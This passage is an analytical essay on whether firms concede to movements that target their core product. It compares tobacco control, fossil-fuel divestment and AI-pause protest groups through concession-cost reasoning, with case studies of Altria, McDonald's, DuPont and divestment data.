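# When a movement targets an industry's core product: tobacco, fossil fuels and AI capability scaling

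## Background: the movements, their demands and what a target firm weighs

Activists who want a company to change usually leave its main business alone. They ask a carmaker to withdraw an offensive advertisement, or a clothing brand to inspect its suppliers' factories, and the firm can agree and go on selling cars or clothes. A few movements make harder demands, which target a firm's core product, the product that brings in most of its revenue or that its value depends on. The tobacco-control movement wants people to buy fewer cigarettes, and the fossil-fuel divestment movement wants coal, oil and gas companies to leave most of their reserves in the ground. Since 2023 several new groups have asked artificial intelligence companies not to train the next, more powerful system. Whether firms ever give up some of their core product before a law or a court makes them is an open question.

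### The movements

Organised opposition to cigarettes in the United States began before there was proof that they kill. Lucy Page Gaston, a teacher and temperance campaigner, founded the Anti-Cigarette League of America in 1899, and two years later it claimed 300,000 members. It wanted outright bans. Between 1890 and 1930 fifteen states passed laws against selling, making, possessing or using cigarettes, but all of them eventually repealed those laws. The modern movement dates from 1964, when an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles and linked smoking to lung cancer, chronic bronchitis, emphysema and heart disease. The lawyer John Banzhaf founded Action on Smoking and Health in 1967. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which dates from 1976, campaigned locally for smoke-free indoor air. Tobacco-control groups now ask governments mostly for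 taxes, advertising limits, warning labels and smoke-free places. Few still ask for a ban, though all their demands would tend to shrink the cigarette market.

The fossil-fuel divestment movement began much later, around 2011, when students at Swarthmore College asked the college to sell its holdings in fossil-fuel companies. In 2012 the climate group 350.org, co-founded by the writer Bill McKibben, took the idea to campuses across the country, and campaigners have since taken it to churches, foundations and pension funds. Divestment means selling, or pledging not to hold, the shares and bonds of a targeted industry, so the request goes to investors and reaches oil companies only indirectly. 350.org also demanded that the companies stop exploring for new reserves, stop lobbying for special treatment, and leave about four-fifths of their existing reserves underground.

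The groups that ask AI developers to slow down are younger still. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023; it wants a temporary halt to the development of the most capable ("frontier") models. Stop AI's founders started their group in 2024 because, by PauseAI's account, PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law in protest. A third group, Stop the AI Race, demands only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same, according to its website as quoted in Financial Express's *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

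The AI groups draw small crowds. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new British group that a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped to set up. In July 2026 Michaël Trazzi, the former AI researcher who runs Stop the AI Race, led a march past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express put the crowd at about 400, while the Hindustan Times headline was *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

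Tobacco campaigners take their case mainly to governments and divestment campaigners to investors, but AI protesters started with the companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts the 2025 hunger strikes, which activists aimed at AI companies, with earlier climate hunger strikes, whose participants wanted governments to listen. The AI protesters' demands are now shifting toward governments. In mid-November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to ask for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. The Greek news site Zougla, in *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), gives one protester's reason: if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

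### Capability scaling and pretraining

The protesters want to stop a particular industrial process. An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a computer program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making one. Engineers run an enormous amount of text through the program, which at every point guesses the next word or word fragment. An algorithm compares each guess with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve similar guesses in future. This takes weeks or months and uses trillions of words and tens of thousands of specialised chips. In later and usually smaller stages, engineers train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks where an automatic score rewards success.

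Capability scaling means making AI models more capable by training each new one with more computing power, more data and better methods. Around 2020, researchers showed that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the inputs grow, though each further cut of the same size takes several times the computing power of the one before. Developers can therefore estimate roughly how much a bigger training run will reduce the error before they pay for it. They find it much harder to foresee what the new model will be able to do, which is a large part of what worries the protesters.

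A limit on scaling therefore restricts models that nobody has built yet. Hindustan Times reports that under the halt Trazzi's group proposes, existing systems would stay in use, companies would stop training larger and more capable ones, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work.

### What a target weighs

Joseph Luders, a political scientist, used the American South of the civil-rights era to study why a firm gives way to one movement and holds out against another. In the *Preface* to *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, Luders (2010) compares a movement's target to a mugging victim told to hand over their money or lose their life. The victim is coerced but still makes a calculation. A movement's target likewise weighs its concession cost, which is what it expects to lose by doing what the movement asks, against its disruption cost, which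 is what it expects to lose from the movement's pressure if it refuses.

In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, a study of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, the sociologist Brayden King distinguishes two ways a company can incur disruption costs. Market disruption hurts the firm's ability to earn and raise money, and King measures it by falls in the share price. Mediated disruption damages the firm's reputation through third parties, above all the press.

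Each of Luders's costs can be high or low, which gives four cases, and he predicts a different response in each. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, a study of the civil-rights movement in Northern Ireland, set them out in a grid like this one:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodate: the target gives the movement what it wants | Vacillate: the target swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |
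| **Low disruption cost** | Conform: the target goes along with local custom | Resist: the target opposes the movement firmly |

Southern lunch counters show how a target can move from one cell to another. Before 1960 the national chain stores defended segregated counters by appealing to local custom, as Luders's conformers do. Then black students began sitting at the counters and refusing to leave. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews 2015) used data on 334 southern cities and found that sit-ins greatly raised the probability that a city's lunch counters would desegregate, even after controlling for local conditions that make protest more likely. Desegregation was also more common where opposition was weak and where black residents had economic leverage. All of this fits Luders's account, but the data cover protests and outcomes, not the losses that store managers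 had in mind.

In Birmingham, Alabama, the property magnate Sidney Smyer led the business elite's push for integration in 1963, after five weeks of boycotts, sit-ins and marches. The historian Kevin Young recounts that Smyer said he was still a segregationist, but "I'm not a damn fool." Refusing had become more damaging, while agreeing would do only modest harm. In *The Calculus of Compromise* (2010), Luders argues that most white southerners likewise preferred segregation but few benefited significantly from it, so resistance was weaker than their opinions would have suggested. The fiercest opposition came from interests that had a lot to lose by conceding and faced little pressure from the movement.

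Cigarette, oil and AI companies weigh the costs they expect, and those expectations can be wrong. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* that desegregation turned out to be very good for southern business. Yet most of the region's businesses had resisted it because they believed segregation was profitable.

Concession costs also depend on what rivals do. Biggs and Andrews report that in Austin, Texas, the managers of the chain stores Woolworths and Kress would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, and in Nashville six stores desegregated on the same day. No store wanted to lose angry white customers to a competitor by acting alone. Stop the AI Race similarly asks each company for a promise that takes effect only if the others make it too, which makes it easy to make. Financial Express reports that when a Bloomberg journalist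 raised the idea of a collective pause in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied "I think so."

Some people do not calculate the way Luders supposes. William Craig, Northern Ireland's Minister of Home Affairs in 1968, faced rising disruption from civil-rights marches and stood to lose loyalist supporters if he gave in. Luders's grid would class him as a vacillator, but he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post for it, and kept resisting afterwards. Turner and De Fazio conclude that ideology and emotion belong in the calculation. These can also encourage concessions, since an executive who half agrees with the protesters may concede more than the money alone would justify.

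### Three kinds of demand

Movements usually make more than one demand, and Luders estimates the costs of each separately. This reference sorts the demands on cigarette makers, oil companies and AI developers into three kinds, which do not come from Luders. A conduct demand is for the firm to change how it advertises, discloses or tests while selling as much as before. A design demand is for a change in the product itself, for example to make it less harmful. A volume demand is for the firm to make or sell less of its core product, or to stop.

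| | Tobacco | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct demand** | Stop advertising cigarettes on television | Publish the emissions that the company's fuels cause | Let outside testers examine a model before release |
| **Design demand** | Cut the nicotine in each cigarette | Take the sulphur out of diesel | Build models that refuse to help with cyberattacks |
| **Volume demand** | Stop selling cigarettes | Leave known reserves in the ground | Stop training models more capable than today's |

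Some demands fit more than one category. A demand for cigarettes with almost no nicotine concerns design, but if smokers lost interest in them, the manufacturer would sell far fewer. A manufacturer that foresaw this would treat the request as a volume demand. Restricting television advertising could also reduce sales, since the advertising exists to sell cigarettes. The table sorts demands by what campaigners ask for, so estimating the cost of compliance requires evidence about sales.

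The AI entry in the bottom row fits least well. A cigarette maker that stopped selling cigarettes would lose its income at once, but an AI developer that stopped training new models could keep selling its existing ones, at least until customers switched to something better. Its loss would come mostly later and would depend on whether competitors also stopped.

Most of what researchers know about corporate concessions concerns the top row. King cites earlier studies that found some concession in at least a quarter of prominent boycotts. In one of his examples, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35 per cent more with minority-owned businesses. The most common grievances in King's data were religious objections, racial discrimination,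 environmental harm and labour disputes, and a firm can usually settle such complaints without abandoning its main business. The success rate of boycotts in general is therefore weak evidence of how often volume demands succeed.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that firms grant conduct demands, offer design changes, and refuse volume demands until law or litigation changes the costs. Much of it follows from Luders's grid. A volume demand on a core product has a high concession cost almost by definition, so the firm should resist while the pressure is weak and vacillate once it grows strong. Vacillating firms offer token concessions, and a promise about advertising or a supposedly safer product is a natural one when a movement wants the firm to sell less. Damages and legal fees can then make refusal more expensive, and a rule that binds every firm can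 make compliance cheaper, because no competitor is left to pick up the lost customers.

The word "until" makes the hypothesis stronger than Luders's account. In his account, a movement could make refusal so expensive, through boycotts or bad publicity alone, that a firm gives up even something valuable. The hypothesis adds the empirical claim that private pressure on a core product does not make refusal that expensive, and historical evidence could show this claim to be false.

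The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be a firm that substantially cut sales of its core product under a movement's pressure, with no law, lawsuit or serious prospect of either. A firm that fought conduct demands as hard as volume demands would also count against it, because the kind of demand would then not explain the firm's response. So would a law or settlement after which firms changed their advertising but sold as much as before, because the hypothesis holds that legal force reduces sales. Firms that ask for regulation of their own product are a harder case. A large firm may welcome a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more, which is consistent with the hypothesis. A firm that lobbied for a rule likely to shrink its own sales, without that advantage, would be evidence against it.

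The hypothesis becomes impossible to refute if a firm's refusal counts as proof that the cost of conceding was high, or if fear of the law can explain every voluntary concession. The cost should be estimated independently of the refusal, for example from the product's share of revenue or the firm's own internal estimates. Fear of the law should count only where a particular bill, lawsuit or regulatory proposal existed at the time, or where the firm's documents mention the worry. Dropping a product because it loses money should not count as a concession.

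A few hundred marchers cause little disruption to companies as large as the AI developers, and the grid predicts that these companies will simply resist any demand for a pause. Yet developers delayed some training in 2026 before any law required it. At face value, this counts against the hypothesis, but how strongly depends on how much the developers gave up and whether they were responding to the movement, protecting themselves from their own systems, or expecting regulators to step in.

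## What it costs a firm to sell less of its main product

A company's accounts are a better guide to what it would lose by selling less than its own claims are, because a company that refuses a demand will naturally say that agreeing would ruin it. Cigarette makers' accounts are especially useful because the companies' sales fall every year and they have to tell shareholders what the decline costs.

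### Ten per cent fewer cigarettes

Altria owns Philip Morris USA, which makes Marlboro for the American market. According to Altria's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), smokeable products (nearly all cigarettes, with a few cigars) brought in $20.5 billion of the group's $23.3 billion in revenue, or 88 per cent. They also earned 88 per cent of its operating profit, excluding write-downs and other one-off items.

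Altria shipped 61.8 billion cigarettes in 2025, 10.0 per cent fewer than in 2024, and estimates that the lower volume reduced its operating profit by $1,651 million. That is about 24 cents for each cigarette it no longer shipped, or $4.80 a pack. The smokeable business had earned $10.8 billion in 2024, so a 10 per cent fall in volume took away about 15 per cent of the profit. The loss was proportionally larger than the fall in volume partly because a factory costs much the same to run when it makes slightly less. The mix of brands probably mattered too, since Marlboro shipments fell while those of Altria's discount brands rose.

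Yet the profit of the smokeable business went up in 2025, by 1.5 per cent. Altria raised the list price of most Marlboro packs four times that year, by 71 cents in all, and higher prices added $1,680 million to revenue, about 54 cents for each pack it still sold. A dearer cigarette costs no more to make, so nearly all of that money became profit. The sum looks like this:

*change in profit = (extra profit per cigarette × cigarettes still sold) − (old profit per cigarette × cigarettes no longer sold)*

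With Altria's figures, the first product is 2.7 cents times 61.8 billion cigarettes, or about $1.67 billion, and the second is 24 cents times 6.8 billion, or about $1.63 billion, so the two nearly cancel. The remaining gain came largely from lower payments per cigarette under the company's legal settlements with the states.

Altria did not choose to sell fewer cigarettes. It attributes the decline to unauthorised flavoured vapes, smokers' tight budgets and some loss of market share. Going by its figures, a cigarette maker could apparently meet a demand to cut volume by 10 per cent at no cost, but only if its competitors sell less too.

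### When rivals keep selling

Altria estimates that the whole American cigarette market shrank by about 8 per cent in 2025. Suppose instead that Altria alone had cut its cigarette supply by a tenth. Smokers who could not find Marlboro would buy Camel, and Altria could not raise its prices much without losing more customers to its rivals. Its gain from higher prices would be close to zero, so it would lose most of the $1.65 billion. The loss would probably recur every year, since smokers who change brands may not come back.

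The campaigners would get little in return. If other manufacturers replaced nine in ten of the cigarettes Altria stopped selling (an invented figure, but not an outlandish one), Americans would smoke about 0.7 billion fewer in a market of roughly 150 billion. Altria would have given up 15 per cent of its profit to reduce smoking by about half of one per cent. The arithmetic is sound, though executives who make this argument are often looking for an excuse.

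A cigarette manufacturer could make money by selling a tenth less if every other manufacturer did the same. Economists usually estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes reduces smoking by about 4 per cent, so a 10 per cent cut in supply would raise the price by roughly a quarter, or $2 on an $8 pack. If Altria kept all of that increase on the 3.1 billion packs it still sold, it would gain about $6 billion and lose $1.65 billion from selling fewer packs. Antitrust law forbids manufacturers to arrange this among themselves, and smuggled cigarettes and illegal vapes would reduce the gain. If a government achieved the same cut with a tax, it would keep the extra money. The cost of a modest volume cut therefore depends as much on what competitors do as on the product, which is also why the Nashville lunch counters desegregated on the same day.

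The calculation works only for modest cuts. A movement that wants smoking to end will push for cuts beyond 10 per cent, and a firm cannot make up for the loss of all its customers by raising prices.

### Something else to sell

A firm loses less from selling less of one product if it can move its customers to another. Altria now calls itself a "tobacco harm reduction company", and its chewing tobacco and nicotine pouches have a higher profit margin than its cigarettes. But their profit in 2025 was only $1.8 billion, before one-off items. Altria would have to nearly double that business to replace the profit from a tenth of its cigarette volume.

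A firm that moves to a substitute would also have to win new customers. Altria sells 45 per cent of American cigarettes but only 15 per cent of nicotine pouches, so a smoker who switches to pouches will probably buy another company's. Altria's vaping business lost $102 million before write-downs and $2.3 billion after them. A substitute helps the public whoever makes it, but it lowers a firm's cost of selling less of its main product only if the firm can sell the substitute itself.

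### Two billion eggs

The campaign for cage-free eggs demanded a physical change of similar scale, but it cost its target far less. In 2015 McDonald's promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American restaurants within ten years. Fortune reported that only 13 million of the 2 billion eggs the company used each year were then cage-free. Paul Shapiro of the Humane Society had lobbied the company for years and was always told that farmers could not supply enough. McDonald's (2019) reported that a third of the supply was cage-free by April 2019, and McDonald's (2024) announced that it had reached 100 per cent two years early.

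Restaurant Dive reported that cage-free eggs cost twice as much as ordinary ones as recently as 2017. If ordinary eggs cost $1 a dozen wholesale, roughly the price that year, McDonald's would pay an extra $167 million a year to buy 2 billion cage-free eggs instead. That is 1.4 per cent of its 2023 operating profit of about $11.6 billion, compared with 15 per cent for Altria.

Even 1.4 per cent is probably too high, because the price gap was narrowing as more farms converted and because franchisees, who own about 95 per cent of McDonald's American restaurants, pay for most of the eggs. Farmers also carried some of the capital cost. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *McDonald's eggs are now 100% cage-free* (2024) describes one Minnesota egg farm that invested millions in a new cage-free building. The premium is about 8 cents an egg, which a restaurant could add to the price of a breakfast sandwich.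 Restaurants also cope with much larger swings in egg prices. Cal-Maine Foods (2026), a large American egg producer, reported that its price for conventional eggs had fallen by 70 per cent in a year.

| | Altria, 10 per cent fewer cigarettes | McDonald's, all eggs cage-free |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly cost** | $1,651 million | about $167 million, before any sharing with franchisees |
| **Share of operating profit** | 15 per cent of the cigarette and cigar business | 1.4 per cent of the company |
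| **Sales of the main product afterwards** | a tenth lower | unchanged |
| **What rivals did or would do** | take most of the lost customers | nearly 200 companies made similar promises |

Whether competitors face the same cost matters as much as the size of the cost. McDonald's competitors were soon buying cage-free eggs too, so its concession left it at little disadvantage. The law played a small part in this, as California had restricted the caging of hens since January 2015, but only for eggs sold in that state.

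A company can give up cigarettes cheaply if they bring in little of its revenue. The American pharmacy chain CVS voluntarily stopped selling tobacco in 2014, wanting customers to see it as a health-care company. It expected to lose about $2 billion in yearly sales, less than 2 per cent of its total of about $127 billion. Campaigners would like the cigarette maker Altria to do the same, but Altria depends on cigarettes.

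### Oil that companies have already found

A cigarette maker that plans to sell less next year can buy less tobacco leaf, but an oil company has already spent much of what it costs to produce next year's oil. Suppose, in round numbers, that a barrel sells for $70 and costs $25 to find and drill for and $15 to pump out. Before the company drills, giving up the barrel costs it $30 in profit. After it drills, it can't recover the $25, which economists call a sunk cost, so leaving the barrel in the ground costs it $55. Each new platform therefore raises the cost of agreeing to stop, and campaigners have more to gain by opposing a new field than by trying to close an old one.

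In the Rolling Stone article *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math*, Bill McKibben (2012) showed how much the divestment campaign was asking fossil fuel companies to give up. Scientists estimated that people could emit about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide by mid-century and still have a four-in-five chance of holding warming below 2°C. Burning all the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795 billion tonnes, so the campaign demanded that the owners leave four-fifths of them underground. McKibben called these reserves the companies' "primary asset", already counted in their share prices and pledged against their loans, and cited an estimate that leaving that share underground would mean writing off $20 trillion. The writer Naomi Klein told him that activists can press most companies to stop paying terrible wages, but that in this industry "wrecking the planet is their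 business model."

The $20 trillion figure may overstate what the reserves are worth today, because profit that arrives later is worth less now. American regulators make oil companies discount the future income from their reserves by 10 per cent a year. At that rate, $100 of profit is worth about $32 if it arrives in twelve years and $2 if it arrives in forty. The large listed companies hold roughly a dozen years of production, so most of their reserves count toward their present value. McKibben's total also includes the reserves of countries such as Venezuela and Kuwait, which have enough oil for many decades, and much of that oil adds little to anyone's wealth now. About two-thirds of the carbon in his total was in coal.

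State ownership also makes the problem of rivals worse. By McKibben's figures, ExxonMobil's reserves would use up a little over 7 per cent of the 565 billion tonnes. Closing every Exxon well would have prevented at most that share of emissions, and less once other producers pumped more to meet the demand.

How much of the carbon budget remains depends on the temperature limit. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts total emissions for 2026 at 43.3 billion tonnes and the budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion, less than four years of emissions at that rate. If the reserves are about as large as in 2012, they hold nearly nineteen times that budget. McKibben used a looser limit of 2°C. The world has already emitted his entire 565 billion tonnes, but climate scientists have also raised their estimates of the budget. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate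 Change, the United Nations' climate-science body, gave a budget of 900 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for a slightly better chance of staying within 2°C than McKibben's. Subtracting about 290 billion tonnes of emissions since then leaves roughly 610 billion. The same reserves would still hold between four and five times that amount, so McKibben's comparison has held up well.

The Global Carbon Project expects emissions from oil to fall by 1.9 per cent in 2026. It attributes this mainly to the energy shock from the Iran conflict, so the drop, like Altria's lost cigarette sales, is not a concession.

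### DuPont and a product it could replace

So far, the firms that gave in had little to lose, and the firms with a lot to lose also had rivals ready to take their sales, so it is hard to tell which factor matters. DuPont's decision to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) helps a little to separate the effect of potential losses from the effect of competition.

CFCs were gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, was the world's largest producer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were dangerous, but then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence was not good enough. Throughout that time CFCs were a minor business for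 the company, with sales of about $600 million by 1987, some 2 per cent of its revenue.

DuPont did not give up CFCs early, even though they made up a small share of its revenue. Some of its customers did, including the household-products firm Johnson Wax, which took CFCs out of its sprays in 1975, before the United States banned them in most aerosols, because other propellants were cheap and worked well. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont knew of possible replacements, but they cost several times as much to make, and it cut back its research on them around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded. No customer would pay more for a replacement while other producers still sold cheap CFCs.

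In 1986 DuPont began to support an international limit on CFCs and stepped up its work on replacements. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that would halve CFC production before the end of the century. Even so, in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three American senators to stop production. Later that month a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as the Antarctic. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

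That went further than the law, since the treaty did not require a complete phase-out until governments amended it in 1990. This counts against the idea that firms give up only what the law requires. But DuPont could see that the treaty was likely to tighten, and it was one of few companies able to make the replacements, so a ban on CFCs would hurt its existing business but create a market for the replacements. The new evidence and DuPont's old promise may have mattered too, since neither the treaty nor the research programme explains why the announcement came in that month.

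### Drugs that nobody was selling yet

Unlike DuPont, which gave up a product it had sold for half a century, German drug companies in the 1980s faced opposition to a product that hardly existed. Activists in Germany, many from the environmental movement and the new Green party, opposed genetic engineering, which let companies make medicines by inserting human genes into bacteria.

A product still in development earns nothing, so giving it up costs the firm no current revenue. The expected loss is also small. Suppose a new drug has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding and would bring in $1 billion of profit in ten years. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, that is worth about $39 million today. No customers depend on the drug, no factory would stand idle without it, and few managers have built careers on it. An AI developer's next model also earns nothing before release, but the company's valuation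 may already include the profit investors expect from it.

In *From Streets to Suites* (2009), Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L. G. Thomas traced how the anti-biotechnology movement affected six German pharmaceutical firms. They found that it worked largely through the firms' internal politics. Public controversy weakened the executives who championed biotechnology, divided the leadership and eroded its shared commitment to the technology. It also made the investment look riskier, but how much that mattered depended on how each firm made decisions. Some firms shifted much more investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany than others did.

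Luders's calculation can account for some of this, since a riskier investment is worth less and so costs less to give up. It explains the differences between the firms less well. All six worked in the same country and industry and faced the same activists, so a theory that treats each company as a single decision-maker weighing costs and benefits would predict more similar responses than they gave.

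Some of these firms also had limited losses, because a company that moves a project from Germany to the United States keeps the project and can sell the drug at home later. Hoechst was one of the firms that kept going. It had made insulin from animal glands since the 1920s and wanted to make human insulin with engineered bacteria in Frankfurt. The American company Eli Lilly had been selling such insulin since 1982, so Hoechst risked losing an existing business to a competitor if it stayed out. Opponents delayed its plant for years, and in 1989 a court halted it because Germany had no law under which to license such a plant. Parliament passed one in 1990, but production did not start until 1998. Hoechst may have persisted because the new product protected its existing business, though one firm's case is not enough to prove that.

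### How much the product's share explains

The share of profit at stake best explains which firms could afford to give way. McDonald's, CVS and DuPont each gave up something worth 2 per cent or less of the business. Altria would lose seven times as much, relative to its size, by giving up a tenth of its cigarettes. Even with a substitute or a treaty, losing the other nine-tenths would hurt Altria.

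A product's small share of sales does not explain when a firm agrees to give it up. CFCs were a minor product for DuPont both when it refused to stop making them in the 1970s and when it agreed to stop in 1988. By then the science had changed, DuPont had the prospect of a replacement it could sell, and a treaty bound its competitors. These changes came too close together to tell which was decisive. My guess is the treaty, because it also made the replacement worth developing, but a good substitute might have been enough on its own, as it was for Johnson Wax.

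Neither DuPont nor the German firms were giving up a core product by revenue, so the two cases cannot show whether a company would give one up if it had a good substitute and its rivals had to do the same. A cigarette maker that dominated the market for nicotine pouches would be a much better test. Altria, with 15 per cent of that market, does not yet dominate it.

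## What boycotts and share sales did to the firms

Altria would lose about $1.65 billion a year if it alone cut its cigarette sales by a tenth. A movement trying to win that concession without help from the law would have to make refusing cost the company more. Campaigners have tried to do this by persuading customers to stop buying and investors to sell their shares. They also hope that a lower share price will make it more expensive for the industry to raise money, and that lenders, graduates and politicians will come to see the industry as disreputable.

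### Customers who stop buying

Cigarettes are hard to boycott because most people who object to the industry don't smoke and most smokers are addicted, so tobacco campaigners targeted the companies' food brands instead. In the 1990s Philip Morris owned Kraft, and R. J. Reynolds belonged to the same company as Nabisco. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Tobacco Dispute on Table* (1990), an anti-smoking group launched a national boycott of Kraft and Nabisco products to make their owners stop marketing cigarettes to minors. INFACT, a Boston group that had earlier boycotted Nestlé and General Electric, took over the boycott in 1994.

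In *The perimetric boycott*, Offen, Smith and Malone (2005) used tobacco companies' internal documents to study INFACT's boycott of them. INFACT wanted the companies to stop marketing that appealed to young people, spreading addiction abroad, interfering in health policy and deceiving people about the dangers of smoking, and to pay the medical costs. More than 200 organisations endorsed the boycott at its height. In a 2000 survey, 16 per cent of respondents who knew Philip Morris said they had boycotted its products in the past year.

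If 16 per cent of Kraft's customers had halved their spending, its sales would have fallen by about 8 per cent, which the company would have noticed. Philip Morris watched the boycott closely and judged the damage "more perceptual than actual". Its staff wrote this in internal papers that became public only through lawsuits, so they had little reason to understate the damage. INFACT disagreed. *Boycotts as an Effective Public Health Strategy* (Moodliar, 2000), written by INFACT's organiser, cites Philip Morris documents as evidence that boycotts do affect a company's profits.

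INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott in June 2003, after governments had agreed on an international tobacco treaty. Offen and colleagues concluded that the companies had met none of the five demands, and thought the demands were too vague and too hard to measure. By 2003, state lawsuits had made the companies contribute to medical costs and give up some marketing to young people, which was close to two of INFACT's demands.

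The demands mostly concerned conduct, so the failure is evidence against the hypothesis that firms grant conduct demands. The evidence is weak, though, because most smokers start before they are adults, and a company that really stopped appealing to young people would be giving up its future customers.

RJR Nabisco separated its food business from its cigarette business in 1999. *Boycott breaks-up RJR Nabisco* (1999), from Corporate Accountability (formerly INFACT), credits investors, consumers and litigation with forcing the split. Investors had pushed for it for years because they thought smoking lawsuits were holding down the value of the food business. Reynolds went on selling cigarettes, and consumers could no longer put pressure on it by boycotting Nabisco foods such as Oreos.

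One of the few successful boycotts of cigarettes themselves aimed to get a company to sell its brands in Israel. In 1956 British American Tobacco agreed to Arab demands that it keep certain brands out of the country. American Jews stopped buying from its US subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, until it gave in five years later. In 1990 the AIDS group ACT UP boycotted Marlboro and Miller beer because Philip Morris supported Jesse Helms, a senator who opposed AIDS funding. The company did not drop Helms, but it gave money to AIDS causes and soon afterwards began advertising to gay customers.

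Offen and colleagues had more hope for boycotts of the institutions around the industry. GLAAD, a gay and lesbian advocacy group, let Brown & Williamson sponsor smoking lounges at its fundraising banquets. A smaller group of gay tobacco-control activists protested from 2001, several long-standing donors threatened to withhold their money, and GLAAD dropped the lounges in 2003. (Offen had helped to found both groups.) GLAAD depended far more on its donors than on a cigarette company, so it gave up little by agreeing. Divestment campaigners rely on the same difference in dependence when they target a university instead of an oil company.

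### Selling the shares

Harvard sold its tobacco shares in 1990, and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, voted in 2000 to sell its own. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*, counted only about 80 organisations and funds that had ever substantially divested from tobacco, out of more than 1,000 that might have. The cigarette makers carried on as before, and their shares did so well that CalPERS's consultants later estimated that staying out had cost the fund about $3 billion.

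When a fund sells a share on the stock exchange, another investor pays the fund, and no money leaves the company. The company received its money when it first issued the share, perhaps decades earlier. Large cigarette makers rarely issue new shares. They spend heavily buying back existing ones, and a lower price lets them buy back more for the same money. Executives paid partly in shares lose money when the price falls, but only if it stays down until they can sell.

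The fossil-fuel campaign grew much larger than the tobacco one. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) traces its growth from November 2012, when 350.org launched a national campaign and Unity College in Maine became the first college to join. By 2014, 181 institutions had pledged to divest, including the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which heirs of Standard Oil's founder had set up. By 2023 the number was 1,591. Religious bodies had made the largest share of pledges by 2016, and some large pension funds and insurers joined later.

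Campaigners put the combined assets of these institutions at about $40 trillion in 2023, but that is the value of everything they own. Becht and colleagues point out that the campaign's database tracks total assets, and that nobody reports how much fossil-fuel stock each institution sold. When Harvard announced in 2021 that it would divest, fossil fuels made up less than 2 per cent of its endowment of about $53 billion. Ireland's state investment fund, which had more than €8 billion, sold €72 million of fossil-fuel shares. Some pledges cover only coal, and some institutions take years to sell.

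### Who sold

Trouvé and Naef (2025), in *Divestment From Fossil Fuels*, studied share ownership rather than pledges, using more than 30 million records of investors' holdings in 312 coal, oil and gas companies from 2004 to 2021. Sixteen Catholic investors sold holdings in the quarter after Pope Francis published his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Eighty-four per cent of the publicly owned British pension funds in the data had divested.

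Some of the investors that campaigners had courted did sell, but others had sold for different reasons. Harvard had sold almost all its reported holdings by 2008, four years before the national campaign began. Trouvé and Naef found only two sovereign wealth funds that had divested, those of Ireland and Singapore. Many governments also own large stakes in oil companies, and no campaign has affected these holdings. Norway holds 69 per cent of Equinor, and Saudi Arabia holds more than 94 per cent of Saudi Aramco.

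The records are unreliable for small investors. Only investors above a size threshold have to report, so a fund that shrinks below it looks as if it had sold everything. Trouvé and Naef date the Irish sale to late 2016, but the fund's annual report gives December 2018 and January 2019. They warn about this problem and trust the data more for very large investors such as BlackRock.

Across investors of every kind, they found that selling followed the oil price. After a sudden fall in the price, the share of investors selling their entire stake in a fossil-fuel company rose for about two quarters. Over longer periods, very few investors reduced their holdings as climate policy became more likely. An investor who sells because oil has become less profitable may well buy again when the price recovers, and the campaign did not cause the sale.

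### What selling does to the cost of capital

Selling could still hurt a company if it pushed the share price down for good. Suppose a share pays its owner $8 a year. At a price of $100, the return is 8 per cent. If the price falls to $99, the next buyer earns 8.08 per cent, and the company must expect to offer new investors about the same. That return is its cost of capital, and when it rises, some projects are no longer worth funding.

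Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect should be. They imagine a market in which every investor wants high returns and dislikes risk, and then let some of the investors refuse to hold the targeted companies. The others must end up owning those shares, and they will do so only at a lower price. The resulting rise in the targeted companies' cost of capital, compared with that of other companies, is approximately

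*rise = M × D × S/(1 − S) × (1 − ρ²)*

- *M* is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets.
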